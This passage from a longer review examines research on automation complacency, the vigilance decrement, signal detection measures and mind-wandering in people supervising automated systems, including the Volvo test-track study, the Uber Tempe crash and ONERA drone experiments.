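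### Whether checking less is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that experiments like the one from 1993 could not show complacency. A supervisor with several things to watch has to leave each of them unattended some of the time. How often they should check a gauge depends on how quickly it can change and how much a missed change would matter. For example, a tank that takes an hour to overflow does not need checking every minute. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some brief faults, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

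On this view, researchers must work out the best rate of checking and then show that people checked less often than that. Parasuraman and colleagues counted misses but did not record how often participants looked at the gauges.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. A check is worth making when

failure probability × chance of catching the failure × loss avoided > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI agent processes invoices and gets one in a thousand wrong. A clerk can check an invoice in half a minute and would catch 80 percent of the errors by checking. Each error caught saves 500 minutes of work later, so checking an invoice saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 500 = 0.4 minutes. Since the check takes 0.5 minutes, the clerk saves time on average by skipping it.

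If the agent actually gets two invoices in a thousand wrong, the expected benefit of a check is 0.8 minutes, and skipping it is a mistake. The break-even point is an error rate of one in 800. Never checking is a good decision only if the error rate is below that, but an observer would see the clerk behave the same way in either case.

The clerk will also find it hard to tell whether the error rate is above or below the line. If the true rate is one in 500, there is about a 37 percent chance that the first 500 invoices will all be correct. The clerk would need to see about 2,400 correct invoices in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 800. They can only learn this by checking invoices, which they are thinking of giving up. The calculation leaves out this benefit of checking, so it underestimates how much a clerk should check an unfamiliar system.

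The chance of catching an error depends on how well the clerk pays attention. At an error rate of two in a thousand, a clerk who catches only half of the errors saves an average of 0.5 minutes per check, which only makes up for the time the check takes. If their mind wanders so much that they catch fewer than half, they would save time by not checking. Mind-wandering could thus give people a reason to check less even if they trusted the system no more than before.

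Some researchers have tried to meet the objection by working out how people ought to check. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to each strategy. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good record did not justify looking less often. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people using constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it with a higher-penalty strategy than the others.

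So far this supports the complacency explanation. But the same people's monitoring became more efficient over time, and the researchers argue that growing trust should have made it worse the longer the automation performed well. However, participants may have been getting better at juggling the tasks, which could have hidden the effect of trust. The result also depends on the costs the researchers chose, and participants may have had different priorities.

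Bahner and colleagues used a more direct measure. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. Verifying a diagnosis required looking at certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it participants viewed. Participants generally viewed too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least.

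This is better evidence than a count of misses because it shows what people did before the failure. But it does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because completely verifying a diagnosis is not always worth the effort. The clerk in the example would be right to skip checks at the lower error rate, but would be complacent by Bahner and colleagues' standard.

Moray and Inagaki are right that researchers have often called people complacent without showing that they should have checked more. But their objection is less reassuring when a supervisor's mistake could kill someone. If an undetected failure did as much harm as losing a million minutes, a half-minute check with an 80 percent chance of catching it would be worthwhile even at a failure rate of one in 1.6 million, and no supervisor could learn from experience that a system fails less often than that.

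The calculation also does not specify whose losses count. A clerk may lose nothing if an invoice is wrong, while the half-minute check takes up their own time. They could therefore skip every check even if they judged the system's reliability correctly. To the employer this looks like complacency, but giving the clerk better information about the error rate would not change it.

### Looking at a failure and missing it

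If complacency only made people look less often, those who did look should catch the failure. Some do not.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Participants could open the system's readings to check a diagnosis, and the researchers could see which ones they opened. Some participants followed a wrong diagnosis without opening the readings that contradicted it. Others opened all the necessary readings and still followed the diagnosis. The researchers suggested that these participants had either discounted the contradictory readings or looked at them without taking them in.

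The same problem arises in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), an experiment in which Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself around a test track, following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag. For 76 of the participants, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning, so they had about three seconds to steer or brake.

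The researchers had told these drivers that they must supervise at all times and that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty of them had also received classroom training about this around a week before. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder to watch the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

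*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and 95 percent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Some of them never touched the steering wheel. The researchers had required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this did not change how they responded.

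The obvious explanation is that these drivers saw the obstacle, waited for the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it would not. This would be a kind of complacency, but it differs from failing to check, because the drivers were checking when it mattered and drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw.

The decoupling hypothesis offers another explanation. Drivers whose minds were wandering may have kept their eyes on the road but recognised the obstacle too late.

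Pipkorn and colleagues tried to reconstruct each driver's response from video, noting when the driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, including surprise. Late surprise could mean that a driver was slow to notice the obstacle, which would favour decoupling. But a driver who saw a garbage bag and assumed that the car would steer around it would also have no reason to look surprised, and the two cases cannot be told apart on video.

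Drivers looked surprised earlier with the balloon car than with the smaller garbage bag, but they did not steer any earlier. If slow perception had been the main problem, drivers who noticed the obstacle sooner should have acted sooner. It seems more likely that they delayed because they were deciding whether they needed to act.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a similar pattern from a driving simulator. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. Drivers supervising the automation began to steer or brake later than drivers in manual control, and had less time to spare before a collision. Yet they were generally no slower to look at the hazard. Automation affected the time of the first look in only one case, involving a pedestrian who never became a hazard, and the researchers warn that this result may be due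 to chance.

Trust may also have affected where drivers looked earlier in the drive. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis of the test-track drives, in which 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had spent little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Others who crashed had kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road or responded slowly to reminders. One would expect complacent drivers to look at the road less, but a fixed stare and slow responses could just as easily come from mind-wandering.

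Drivers rated their trust after they had met the obstacle, which weakens the evidence for the trust explanation. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag may well infer that they had expected the car to avoid it. The same problem affects research on mind-wandering, where participants in Polychroni and colleagues' experiments inferred from a red dot that their minds had wandered. Trust ratings collected before the obstacle appeared would be more convincing.

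Victor and colleagues also did not ask drivers what they had been thinking about during the drive. About once a lap, roughly every six minutes, they did ask drivers how sleepy they were, which may have made the drivers more alert than they would have been on an ordinary road.

Expectations can make people miss things in plain view even when their minds are not wandering. A driver who is sure that the car avoids obstacles may give a bag in the lane no more thought than a tree beside it. Looking without noticing is therefore not evidence for decoupling in particular. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could test what else people remember from the same moment. A driver who was waiting for the automation to act should remember details such as the obstacle's colour and which way the car in front had swerved, while one whose mind had wandered should remember little of anything.

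The same test would help interpret the results of Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment. Participants who noticed a contradictory reading but discounted it should be able to say what it was, while those who never took it in should not. If participants could not recall only the readings that contradicted the aid, expectation would be the better explanation, but if they could not recall the others either, their attention had probably been elsewhere.

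Expectation explains most of what happened with the drivers, and the results can be accounted for without decoupling. They do not rule it out, however, and some of the 21 may have crashed for different reasons from the rest. The two causes can also occur separately. Gouraud and colleagues found that people trusted a less reliable autopilot less but reported unrelated mind-wandering about as often.

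### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

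The vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

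The operator was distracted by a phone rather than mind-wandering, and looking at the phone is enough to explain not seeing the road, without a theory about weakened perception. Thought probes can also record the two separately. Gouraud and colleagues offered external distraction as its own answer, and it made up only 3 percent of reports. But their participants sat in a laboratory in front of an experimenter's screen, and people who work alone with a phone within reach may be distracted in this way far more often.

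The Board described the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible, because the operator looked away repeatedly during a trip in which the vehicle mostly drove itself without trouble. But the Board inferred the complacency largely from the distraction. People also use phones while steering cars themselves, when they can hardly be trusting automation. The operator might have picked up the phone for relief from boredom or from the strain of watching an empty road at night.

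Investigators could tell whether trust or boredom led an operator to look at a phone if they knew how the same operator behaved in a less reliable vehicle. An operator who looked because they trusted the automation should put the phone away after a few alarming failures, while one who mainly wanted relief from a dull task might soon pick it up again.

The Board also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test vehicles from two operators to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings they had of operators' behaviour. Under Parasuraman and Manzey's model, an operator who looked at a phone on earlier trips would have arrived safely and heard no complaint, and so had little reason to stop.

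## The view that time on task drains or redirects effort

People can supervise a system worse in the second hour than in the first even if their trust in it hasn't grown. A plant operator may start a shift determined to read every gauge, do so for twenty minutes, and then begin to skim because careful reading has become too hard or no longer seems worth the effort.

Researchers disagree about what changes as an operator spends more time on a task. Some think watching uses up something the brain needs, so the operator cannot do better however much they want to. Others think the operator still has what they need but has turned their effort to something else, such as a daydream or a phone.

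### Three accounts of the decline

According to the depletion account of the vigilance decrement, a watch uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. Psychologists had long regarded monitoring as undemanding and attributed the decrement to low arousal, because too little happened to keep people alert. Grier and colleagues (2003) pointed out that people find vigilance tasks demanding and stressful, which one would not expect if they were merely under-stimulated. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) also argued that monitoring is hard, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

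It is less clear what these resources are. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, say they are the specific resources people use to control attention and hold information in mind, not a general store of willpower. They cite studies in which blood flow in the brain fell as people detected fewer signals. Others have proposed a physical fuel, such as the sugar reserves in the cells that support neurons. But blood flow might also fall because people are trying less hard, so the drop does not show that a fuel has run out. Critics have long called the theory circular, since worse performance is often the only evidence that the resource has shrunk. Helton and Russell accept that the theory's supporters have often been vague about the resource and have not tested it strictly enough.

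Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, propose that the total amount of attention stays the same and that people lose control over where it goes. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, set the theory out in six points, which amount to the following:

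1. The task and mind-wandering draw on the same limited attention.
2. Whatever mind-wandering uses is not available for the task.
3. Mind-wandering is the mind's default state, so attention always tends to drift towards it.
4. People keep their attention on the task through executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and act on it.
5. This control weakens as time on task increases.
6. Mind-wandering does no harm as long as the task does not need all of a person's attention.

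Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, also reject the idea of a draining resource. They propose that people keep comparing the costs and benefits of staying with a task. An operator watching a quiet gauge could use that attention to plan a holiday instead, and the feeling of effort reflects what they give up by not doing so. The longer nothing happens, the less the gauge seems worth watching. On this account, operators daydream for much the same reason they reach for a phone. The account also explains why monitoring feels like hard work, so reports of effort and stress do not specifically support depletion.

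The accounts make different predictions about what should speed up or slow down the decline:

| Account | Harder tasks | Rewards | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Performance falls faster | Little help, because a reward does not refill the resource | Full rest helps most, and another task helps less the more it uses the same resource |
| Weakening control | Performance falls faster, because the task leaves less attention to spare | Help if they strengthen control | Help if control recovers |
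| Comparison with alternatives | Performance falls faster only if the difficulty makes the task seem less worthwhile | Help, because they make the task worth more | Help if the task seems more worthwhile afterwards |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The six points of the control account do not mention rewards or breaks, so its entries for those are inferences. The comparison account can also fit different effects of difficulty, because a harder task can be more interesting as well as more unpleasant.

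### Testing the accounts with breaks, difficulty and rewards

Helton and Russell tested the prediction about breaks. In their second experiment, 521 students watched a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of 20. After about three and a half minutes, some rested for just under two minutes while a countdown showed the time left. Others continued the task or switched to one of three different tasks: watching for a particular letter, remembering a set of letters, or remembering where dots had appeared.

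If the depletion account is right, rest should help most, followed by remembering letters, which has the least in common with watching for an oval in a certain place. Watching for a letter and remembering positions should come next, in either order, and carrying on should be worst. The students' accuracy and reaction times both fitted this prediction. Helton and Russell note that only two of the 120 possible orders would fit, so the probability of a random order fitting is 0.017.

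This overstates the evidence for depletion, because almost any theory would predict that rest is best and carrying on is worst. With those two places fixed, the other three tasks can come in six orders, two of which fit the prediction, so a random order would fit it one time in three. The reaction times are not a fully separate test, because they come from the same students.

Helton and Russell also argue that boredom theories cannot explain the results, because a countdown is no more stimulating than a memory task. This is a good objection to the idea that people simply need more stimulation. It is weaker against Kurzban and colleagues, because students who rested could think about whatever they liked and may have been more willing to return to the ovals afterwards. Helton and Russell did not ask what the students were thinking about.

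The evidence on harder tasks is mixed. Guidetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Desmond and colleagues in which people looked at pairs of digits. In one version, they had to notice when one digit was slightly smaller than the other. In the other, they had to remember the size of each pair and notice when the next pair was smaller. Remembering should have drained people faster, but their performance fell more steeply in the version that didn't require it.

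The depletion account has difficulty explaining why rewards and feedback can reduce the decline in vigilance. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, cite several experiments in which one or the other did so. In one experiment from *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), people did an 18-minute vigilance task, and some received periodic feedback on their performance. Sensitivity fell in both groups, but the standardised fall was 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without it.

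If people have used up a resource, feedback on how they are doing should not restore much of their performance. Much of the decline therefore seems to depend on how much effort people are willing to make. The rest could still be depletion, or the feedback may not have been motivating enough to prevent it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

On the depletion account, as Fraulini and colleagues (2017) describe it, sensitivity declines because people use up mental resources faster than they can replenish them. Depleted watchers should therefore become worse at telling a signal from normal operation. If they merely adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, their sensitivity should stay the same.

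Suppose a pressure gauge averages 100 when a plant is running normally and 120 when a valve has stuck. The standard deviation is 10 in both cases, so the two sets of readings overlap. An operator who reports a fault whenever the reading is above 110 will catch 84 percent of faults and raise a false alarm on 16 percent of normal readings. If the operator later waits for a reading above 115, they will catch only 69 percent of faults, but the false alarm rate will fall to 7 percent.

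Researchers calculate sensitivity, written *d′*, as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For the operator's original cut-off, this gives 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.0. For the stricter one it gives 0.50 − (−1.48), which is also about 2.0. The operator misses nearly twice as many faults as before, but is just as good at telling a fault from normal operation.

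Now suppose the operator keeps the cut-off at 110 but has become worse at reading the gauge, so that a stuck valve looks to them like a reading of around 115. They will again catch 69 percent of faults but still raise false alarms on 16 percent of normal readings, and *d′* will fall to about 1.5. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) stress in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers who record only how many signals people catch cannot tell these cases apart.

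Even counting false alarms may not be enough, because people in vigilance experiments often raise hardly any. Suppose a clearer fault pushes the gauge to around 140, and an operator moves their cut-off from 130 to 135. Hits fall from 84 to 69 percent, as before, and false alarms fall from about one in 740 normal readings to one in 4,300. In a session with 200 normal readings, the researcher will probably see no false alarms at either cut-off. Hits will have fallen while false alarms seem unchanged, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

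Thomson, Besner and Smilek raised this objection in 2016 and tested it in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. Participants watched for words that named four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included lures, which named creatures without four legs and so prompted false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted responses to all the words. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

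Fraulini and colleagues disputed this argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it left out much of the older research. In a 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Parasuraman had earlier found a loss only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But Klein and Feltmate accept that too few false alarms can produce a spurious loss. The many older studies that report a loss are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

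### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The proportion of rows with a larger disc varied from 2 to 36 percent. When larger discs were rarer, participants were more cautious about reporting them, so they caught a smaller share and raised fewer false alarms. They also became more cautious as the task went on, especially when larger discs were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

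This caution can be sensible. If half of all readings on the pressure gauge came from a stuck valve, an operator who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would set the cut-off at 110. If only 2 percent did, the best cut-off would be about 129, and even a fully attentive operator using it would catch only 17 percent of faults.

The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing a stuck valve did 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cut-off would be 110 again, even with faults at 2 percent. An operator who hears complaints about false alarms but rarely learns of a miss may settle on a cut-off that avoids complaints but endangers the plant.

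People may also grow stricter about what they report as a signal during a watch, because they expect too many signals at first and then learn how rare they are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this explanation. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement comes from learning and would occur even in someone who never tired.

Adopting a strict criterion is close to complacency, since in both cases people adjust to what they have seen. But a complacent operator looks at the gauge less often, while an operator with a strict criterion may look just as often but need more evidence before deciding that something is wrong.

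### Lapses of attention

Sensitivity and criterion describe how people judge a signal when they are paying attention. An operator who is paying no attention at all will miss even an unmistakable fault, which is called a lapse.

McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found a way to measure lapses separately. Their 356 participants saw 40 pairs of small marks a minute in flickering visual noise and had to report when the marks were further apart than a set distance. Because the gap varied, the researchers could plot how often people responded to gaps of each width. Such a plot forms an S-shaped psychometric curve, which rises from narrow gaps that people rarely report to wide ones that they nearly always report.

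A loss of sensitivity makes the middle of the curve less steep. A stricter criterion moves the curve towards wider gaps without changing its shape. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people sometimes fail to report even the widest gaps. Guesses raise the bottom, because people sometimes respond to gaps that are obviously too narrow.

As the task went on, participants became more cautious, lapsed more and guessed less often that a target was present. The researchers had chosen the fast pace and visual noise to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence that no such loss occurred. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had seemed to show a loss, and traced that result to a badly specified statistical model.

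Evidence for a loss of sensitivity has weakened as researchers have used this method on more people. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found signs of greater caution, more lapses and lower sensitivity in 99 young adults. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and attributed the decline to caution and lapses. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) found no strong evidence either way about sensitivity in an online task. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of task and found greater caution but no loss of sensitivity.

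The experiment on periodic feedback found that sensitivity fell, which seems to contradict these results. However, its measure of sensitivity was based only on hits and false alarms, and lapses of attention can distort that measure. If the operator with a cut-off of 110 pays no attention for a fifth of the watch, hits will drop from 84 to 67 percent and false alarms from 16 to 13 percent. *d′* will then appear to fall from 2.0 to 1.6, even though the operator reads the gauge as well as ever when looking at it.

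These findings count against the depletion account in its usual form. Its supporters could reply that depleted people lapse more often, but they would then have to give up the claim that a long watch reduces the ability to tell signals from noise. They would also have to explain why depletion leaves that ability intact between lapses.

The findings also complicate the decoupling hypothesis. If mind-wandering usually dims perception a little, as the slightly smaller P300s suggest, then more mind-wandering late in the task should have made the middle of the curve less steep. The lower top of the curve suggests instead that people sometimes missed the marks entirely. Deep daydreams would be expected to cause such lapses, but so would dozing or looking away, and the curves don't show which of these happened.

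### Whether mind-wandering causes the decline

People's minds wander more as a task goes on. This contradicts a prediction that Guidetti and colleagues list for the depletion account, that minds should wander less if people simply run out of a resource that mind-wandering also uses. Schwartzman and colleagues investigated whether the increase is connected to people's worsening performance.

The researchers had 310 students do a 10-minute version of the SART online, with 3 as the forbidden digit. Fifteen times during the task, the students answered a probe by rating their attention from 1 ("completely on-task") to 5 ("completely off-task"). From the first third of the task to the last, accuracy fell by 6.9 percent, on a measure that combines correct and incorrect key presses, and mind-wandering rose by 26 percent.

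The 26 percent increase is hard to interpret because its size depends on the rating scale starting at 1. The average rating rose from about 1.44 to 1.82, so most students still described themselves as largely on task at the end.

The researchers then found that students whose mind-wandering rose faster also tended to lose accuracy faster, with a correlation of −0.48 between the slopes for mind-wandering and accuracy. These students' reaction times also tended to become more variable (r = 0.38).

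The −0.48 estimate is less precise than it looks. Each block contained only five 3s, so a single slip changed a student's score considerably. The published estimates also include a negative variance for the differences between students' accuracy slopes, which is impossible for a real variance and usually means the data were too noisy for the model. The correlation with reaction times does not have this problem and is probably more reliable.

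Still, Zanesco and colleagues found the same pattern in a large study of military service members, on which Schwartzman and colleagues modelled their experiment. The earlier study used a 20-minute SART, and performance fell more in people whose minds wandered increasingly as the task went on. The relationship was strong, so the link is unlikely to be an accident of one short online task.

Mind-wandering may not have caused the decline. Growing boredom could make people daydream more and press the keys less carefully. If boredom had a correlation of 0.7 with each slope, and the slopes were otherwise unrelated, they would still have a correlation of about 0.49 with each other, as strong as the one Schwartzman and colleagues found. Sleepiness could have the same effect.

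Mistakes may also have influenced the students' reports of mind-wandering, as apparent mistakes did in Polychroni and colleagues' experiments. Students who made more and more mistakes may have reported more and more mind-wandering, even if their thoughts had changed little.

Correlated slopes are also weak evidence that operators miss gauges while they are daydreaming. Suppose one operator daydreams more and misses more gauges in the second half of a shift, while another does neither. Across the two operators, the slopes for daydreaming and misses will be correlated even if the first operator never missed a gauge during a daydream.

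Schwartzman and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation also cannot show whether control weakens or people compare the task with alternatives, because both accounts predict it. Students who said they were more motivated or interested showed smaller increases in mind-wandering and in the variability of their reactions, which fits the comparison account. But their accuracy did not decline more slowly, and they rated their motivation only after finishing, when they may have judged it by how the task had gone.

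To show that mind-wandering causes the decline, researchers need to change how much people's minds wander and see whether performance changes too. Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, and concluded that mind-wandering and the decline are not "two sides of the same coin".

Their 78 participants did an 18-minute SART. Half had to withhold their response to one digit in nine, which the researchers called the high-demand version, and the others to two digits in nine. Some participants in each group received a weak electric current through the scalp over the left prefrontal cortex, a treatment that earlier studies had found to increase mind-wandering. The rest received a sham treatment that felt similar.

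In the high-demand version, participants held back correctly 59 percent of the time in the first quarter of the task and 50 percent in the last. In the low-demand version, they stayed at about 65 percent throughout. The version made no difference to how much their minds wandered, but the current increased mind-wandering. In the second half, people who received it reported mind-wandering at 53 percent of probes, compared with 42 percent in the sham group, but their performance did not decline any faster.

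Martínez-Pérez and colleagues take this as evidence for depletion and against the control account, but the result fits the control account better than they suggest. On that account, mind-wandering does no harm when a task leaves attention to spare, so people should daydream more in the low-demand version without doing worse. The high-demand version also made the forbidden digit rarer, and people miss rare targets more often for reasons unrelated to depletion.

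The effect of the current is more relevant because the current directly increased mind-wandering. If mind-wandering causes the decline, people who received the current should have got worse faster. But even if mind-wandering lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points whenever it occurred, an extra 11 points of mind-wandering would reduce average accuracy by only about 4 points, which a study with roughly 39 people in each group could easily miss. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues also acknowledge a debate about whether this kind of stimulation reliably increases mind-wandering.

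They found no significant correlation between mind-wandering and the decline either. The correlation for overall mind-wandering was −0.21, and with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about zero to −0.41. They also correlated the decline with total mind-wandering, while Schwartzman and colleagues used the increase in mind-wandering. Someone who daydreams steadily throughout has a high total but no increase, so the two studies do not really contradict each other.

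An earlier experiment from the same laboratory gives better evidence that something besides mind-wandering is at work. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* (Martínez-Pérez, Baños and colleagues, 2021), 30 people did the SART and, in a separate session, pressed a button as soon as a red circle appeared. In the red-circle task, mind-wandering rose between the first and second quarters and then levelled off, but reactions slowed at a roughly constant rate over the whole 18 minutes. If mind-wandering were the only cause, reactions should have stopped slowing when it levelled off. The study was small, and daydreams may have become deeper without becoming more frequent, but their frequency alone does not explain the result.

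Mind-wandering probably contributes to the vigilance decrement, but nobody has shown how much. It could explain some of the increase in lapses. It does not explain the stricter criterion well, because a daydreaming operator takes in less evidence from a gauge rather than requiring more.

### Several causes at once

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek introduced a collection of new studies in *Advances in vigilance research* in September 2026, and concluded that no single theory so far fully explains the vigilance decrement. They think it arises from a combination of weakening control, motivation, the appeal of other activities, mind-wandering, the surroundings and the limits of the brain. This is a notable concession from Smilek, who is one of the three researchers who proposed the control account.

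The evidence supports their conclusion, and they are right that the effects of motivation are hard to explain if people have run out of a resource. But psychologists have long known that one theory would not be enough. According to Klein and Feltmate, Donald Broadbent, who had helped bring sensitivity and criterion into this research, wrote this in 1971. A theory with half a dozen causes can also explain almost any result after the fact, unless it predicts which cause will matter most in a particular job.

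The work on criterion and lapses suggests that supervisors who judge borderline cases, such as a slightly high pressure or a slightly odd payment, should miss more of them as they learn how rarely anything is wrong and adopt a stricter criterion. The stricter criterion should have less effect on supervisors who watch for an unmistakable failure, such as a pump that stops. Most of their misses should come from lapses.

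## Experiments that measured mind-wandering in people supervising automation

A few researchers have asked people what they were thinking about while they supervised automation. Decoupling, complacency and depletion predict different results in such experiments:

| Condition or measure | Decoupling | Complacency | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reliability | More misses only if people's minds wander more | People check less and miss a larger share of failures | Little change if watching is just as demanding |
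| A second task | Fewer misses from daydreaming, because people have less chance to daydream | People check the automation less and miss more | Performance falls faster, because resources run down sooner |
| More time on task | Misses increase only as far as mind-wandering does | Misses increase while the system keeps working | Misses increase until people rest |
| Gaze | People look at a failure without taking it in | People look less often at what the automation handles | No firm prediction, apart from signs of fatigue |
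| Reported thoughts | Misses cluster around off-task thoughts | Misses also occur while people think about another part of the job | Misses increase with time even in people who report being on task |
| Just after a failure | The failure may end a daydream, but another can soon begin | People check more for a while | No recovery without rest |

The explanations can also combine. A supervisor who trusts a system may feel free to daydream, and daydreaming may then weaken their perception. In that case, a more reliable system would lead to more mind-wandering. Researchers at ONERA tested parts of this idea in two experiments.

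### Flying a drone and supervising one

In *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (2018), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian compared people doing a task with the same people supervising an automated system that did it. Seventeen ONERA volunteers watched a simulated drone on a radar-like screen. A group of obstacles appeared about every 45 seconds, one of them in the drone's path.

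In the manual session, participants clicked to pass on the left or right, then clicked again to return to the route. In the automated session, on another day, an autopilot did both, and participants clicked a button to acknowledge each manoeuvre. If the autopilot turned the wrong way, they were supposed to click another button to make the drone change altitude. Participants therefore clicked about equally often in both sessions, which differed mainly in whether the participant or the autopilot made the decisions.

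About every two minutes, a probe appeared on a second screen, and participants reported whether their attention had been on the task, on something related to the task (such as their own performance), on something unrelated, or on an outside distraction. Gouraud and colleagues counted only unrelated thoughts as mind-wandering. They divided each session into four ten-minute blocks with five probes each.

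Participants reported mind-wandering at 49 percent of the probes. In the manual session, the rate did not change significantly over time. In the automated session, it was about the same as in the manual session for the first 20 minutes, then rose, and was significantly higher in the third and fourth blocks than in the first two.

Both sessions were the same length, so time on task alone cannot explain the increase, but drowsiness might. Participants rated the manual session as more demanding (6.7 against 4.9 on a 20-point scale), and having to choose a direction every 45 seconds may have kept them awake.

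Gouraud and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is complacency. The autopilot made no errors for most of the session, so participants may have concluded that they did not need to supervise it and turned to more interesting thoughts. The second is that participants lost their sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling what happens. The acknowledgement button had no effect on the drone, so participants may have felt less responsible for it and lost motivation.

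An experiment could test whether loss of agency or trust in the automation makes minds wander by giving some participants a button to approve or reject each manoeuvre, while others can only acknowledge it. If loss of agency is the cause, participants who can approve or reject manoeuvres should daydream less. If trust is the cause, the two groups should daydream about equally.

The autopilot made its only error at the end of the third block. If trust had caused the mind-wandering, one might expect less of it in the fourth block, but the rate stayed above that of the first two. This is only weak evidence against trust as the cause, because participants may have become more careful for just a minute or two, and five probes spread over ten minutes could easily miss that.

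The experiment shows that automation can increase mind-wandering even when people have just as many buttons to press. It could not show whether mind-wandering makes people miss failures, because each participant had only one autopilot error to catch in the main session and performance stayed very high in both sessions.

### A better and a worse autopilot

In their second experiment, Gouraud and colleagues varied how often the autopilot failed. Sixteen people who had never used the simulator supervised it in two 50-minute sessions on different days. The autopilot turned the wrong way at 5 of the 67 groups of obstacles (7 percent) in one session and at 27 (40 percent) in the other. The researchers expected more mind-wandering with the more reliable autopilot, because they thought participants would trust it more.

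At each probe, participants also rated their trust in the autopilot on a five-point scale. They gave the better autopilot an average of 3.8 and the worse one 2.9, so they had noticed the difference. But the rate of unrelated thoughts did not differ significantly between the two sessions (p = 0.52), and participants' trust ratings did not predict that rate (p = 0.90). On average across both sessions, unrelated thoughts rose from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten.

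Participants seem to have daydreamed about as often while supervising an autopilot that was wrong 40% of the time as they did with a more reliable one. This is decent evidence that people's minds can wander even when they don't trust a system much.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that trust has no effect, although the paper's title calls mind-wandering "independent" from reliability. A p-value of 0.52 means that, if reliability made no difference, about half of such experiments would find a gap at least as large as this one. It does not give the probability that reliability makes no difference, and a real but modest effect could easily produce the same p-value.

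If the better autopilot had raised mind-wandering from 33 to 38 percent, the experiment would probably not have detected it. Each participant answered only 20 to 25 probes per session and reported unrelated thoughts at about 36 percent of them. By a rough calculation, chance alone would leave the average difference between sessions uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because people's minds wander more on some days than on others.

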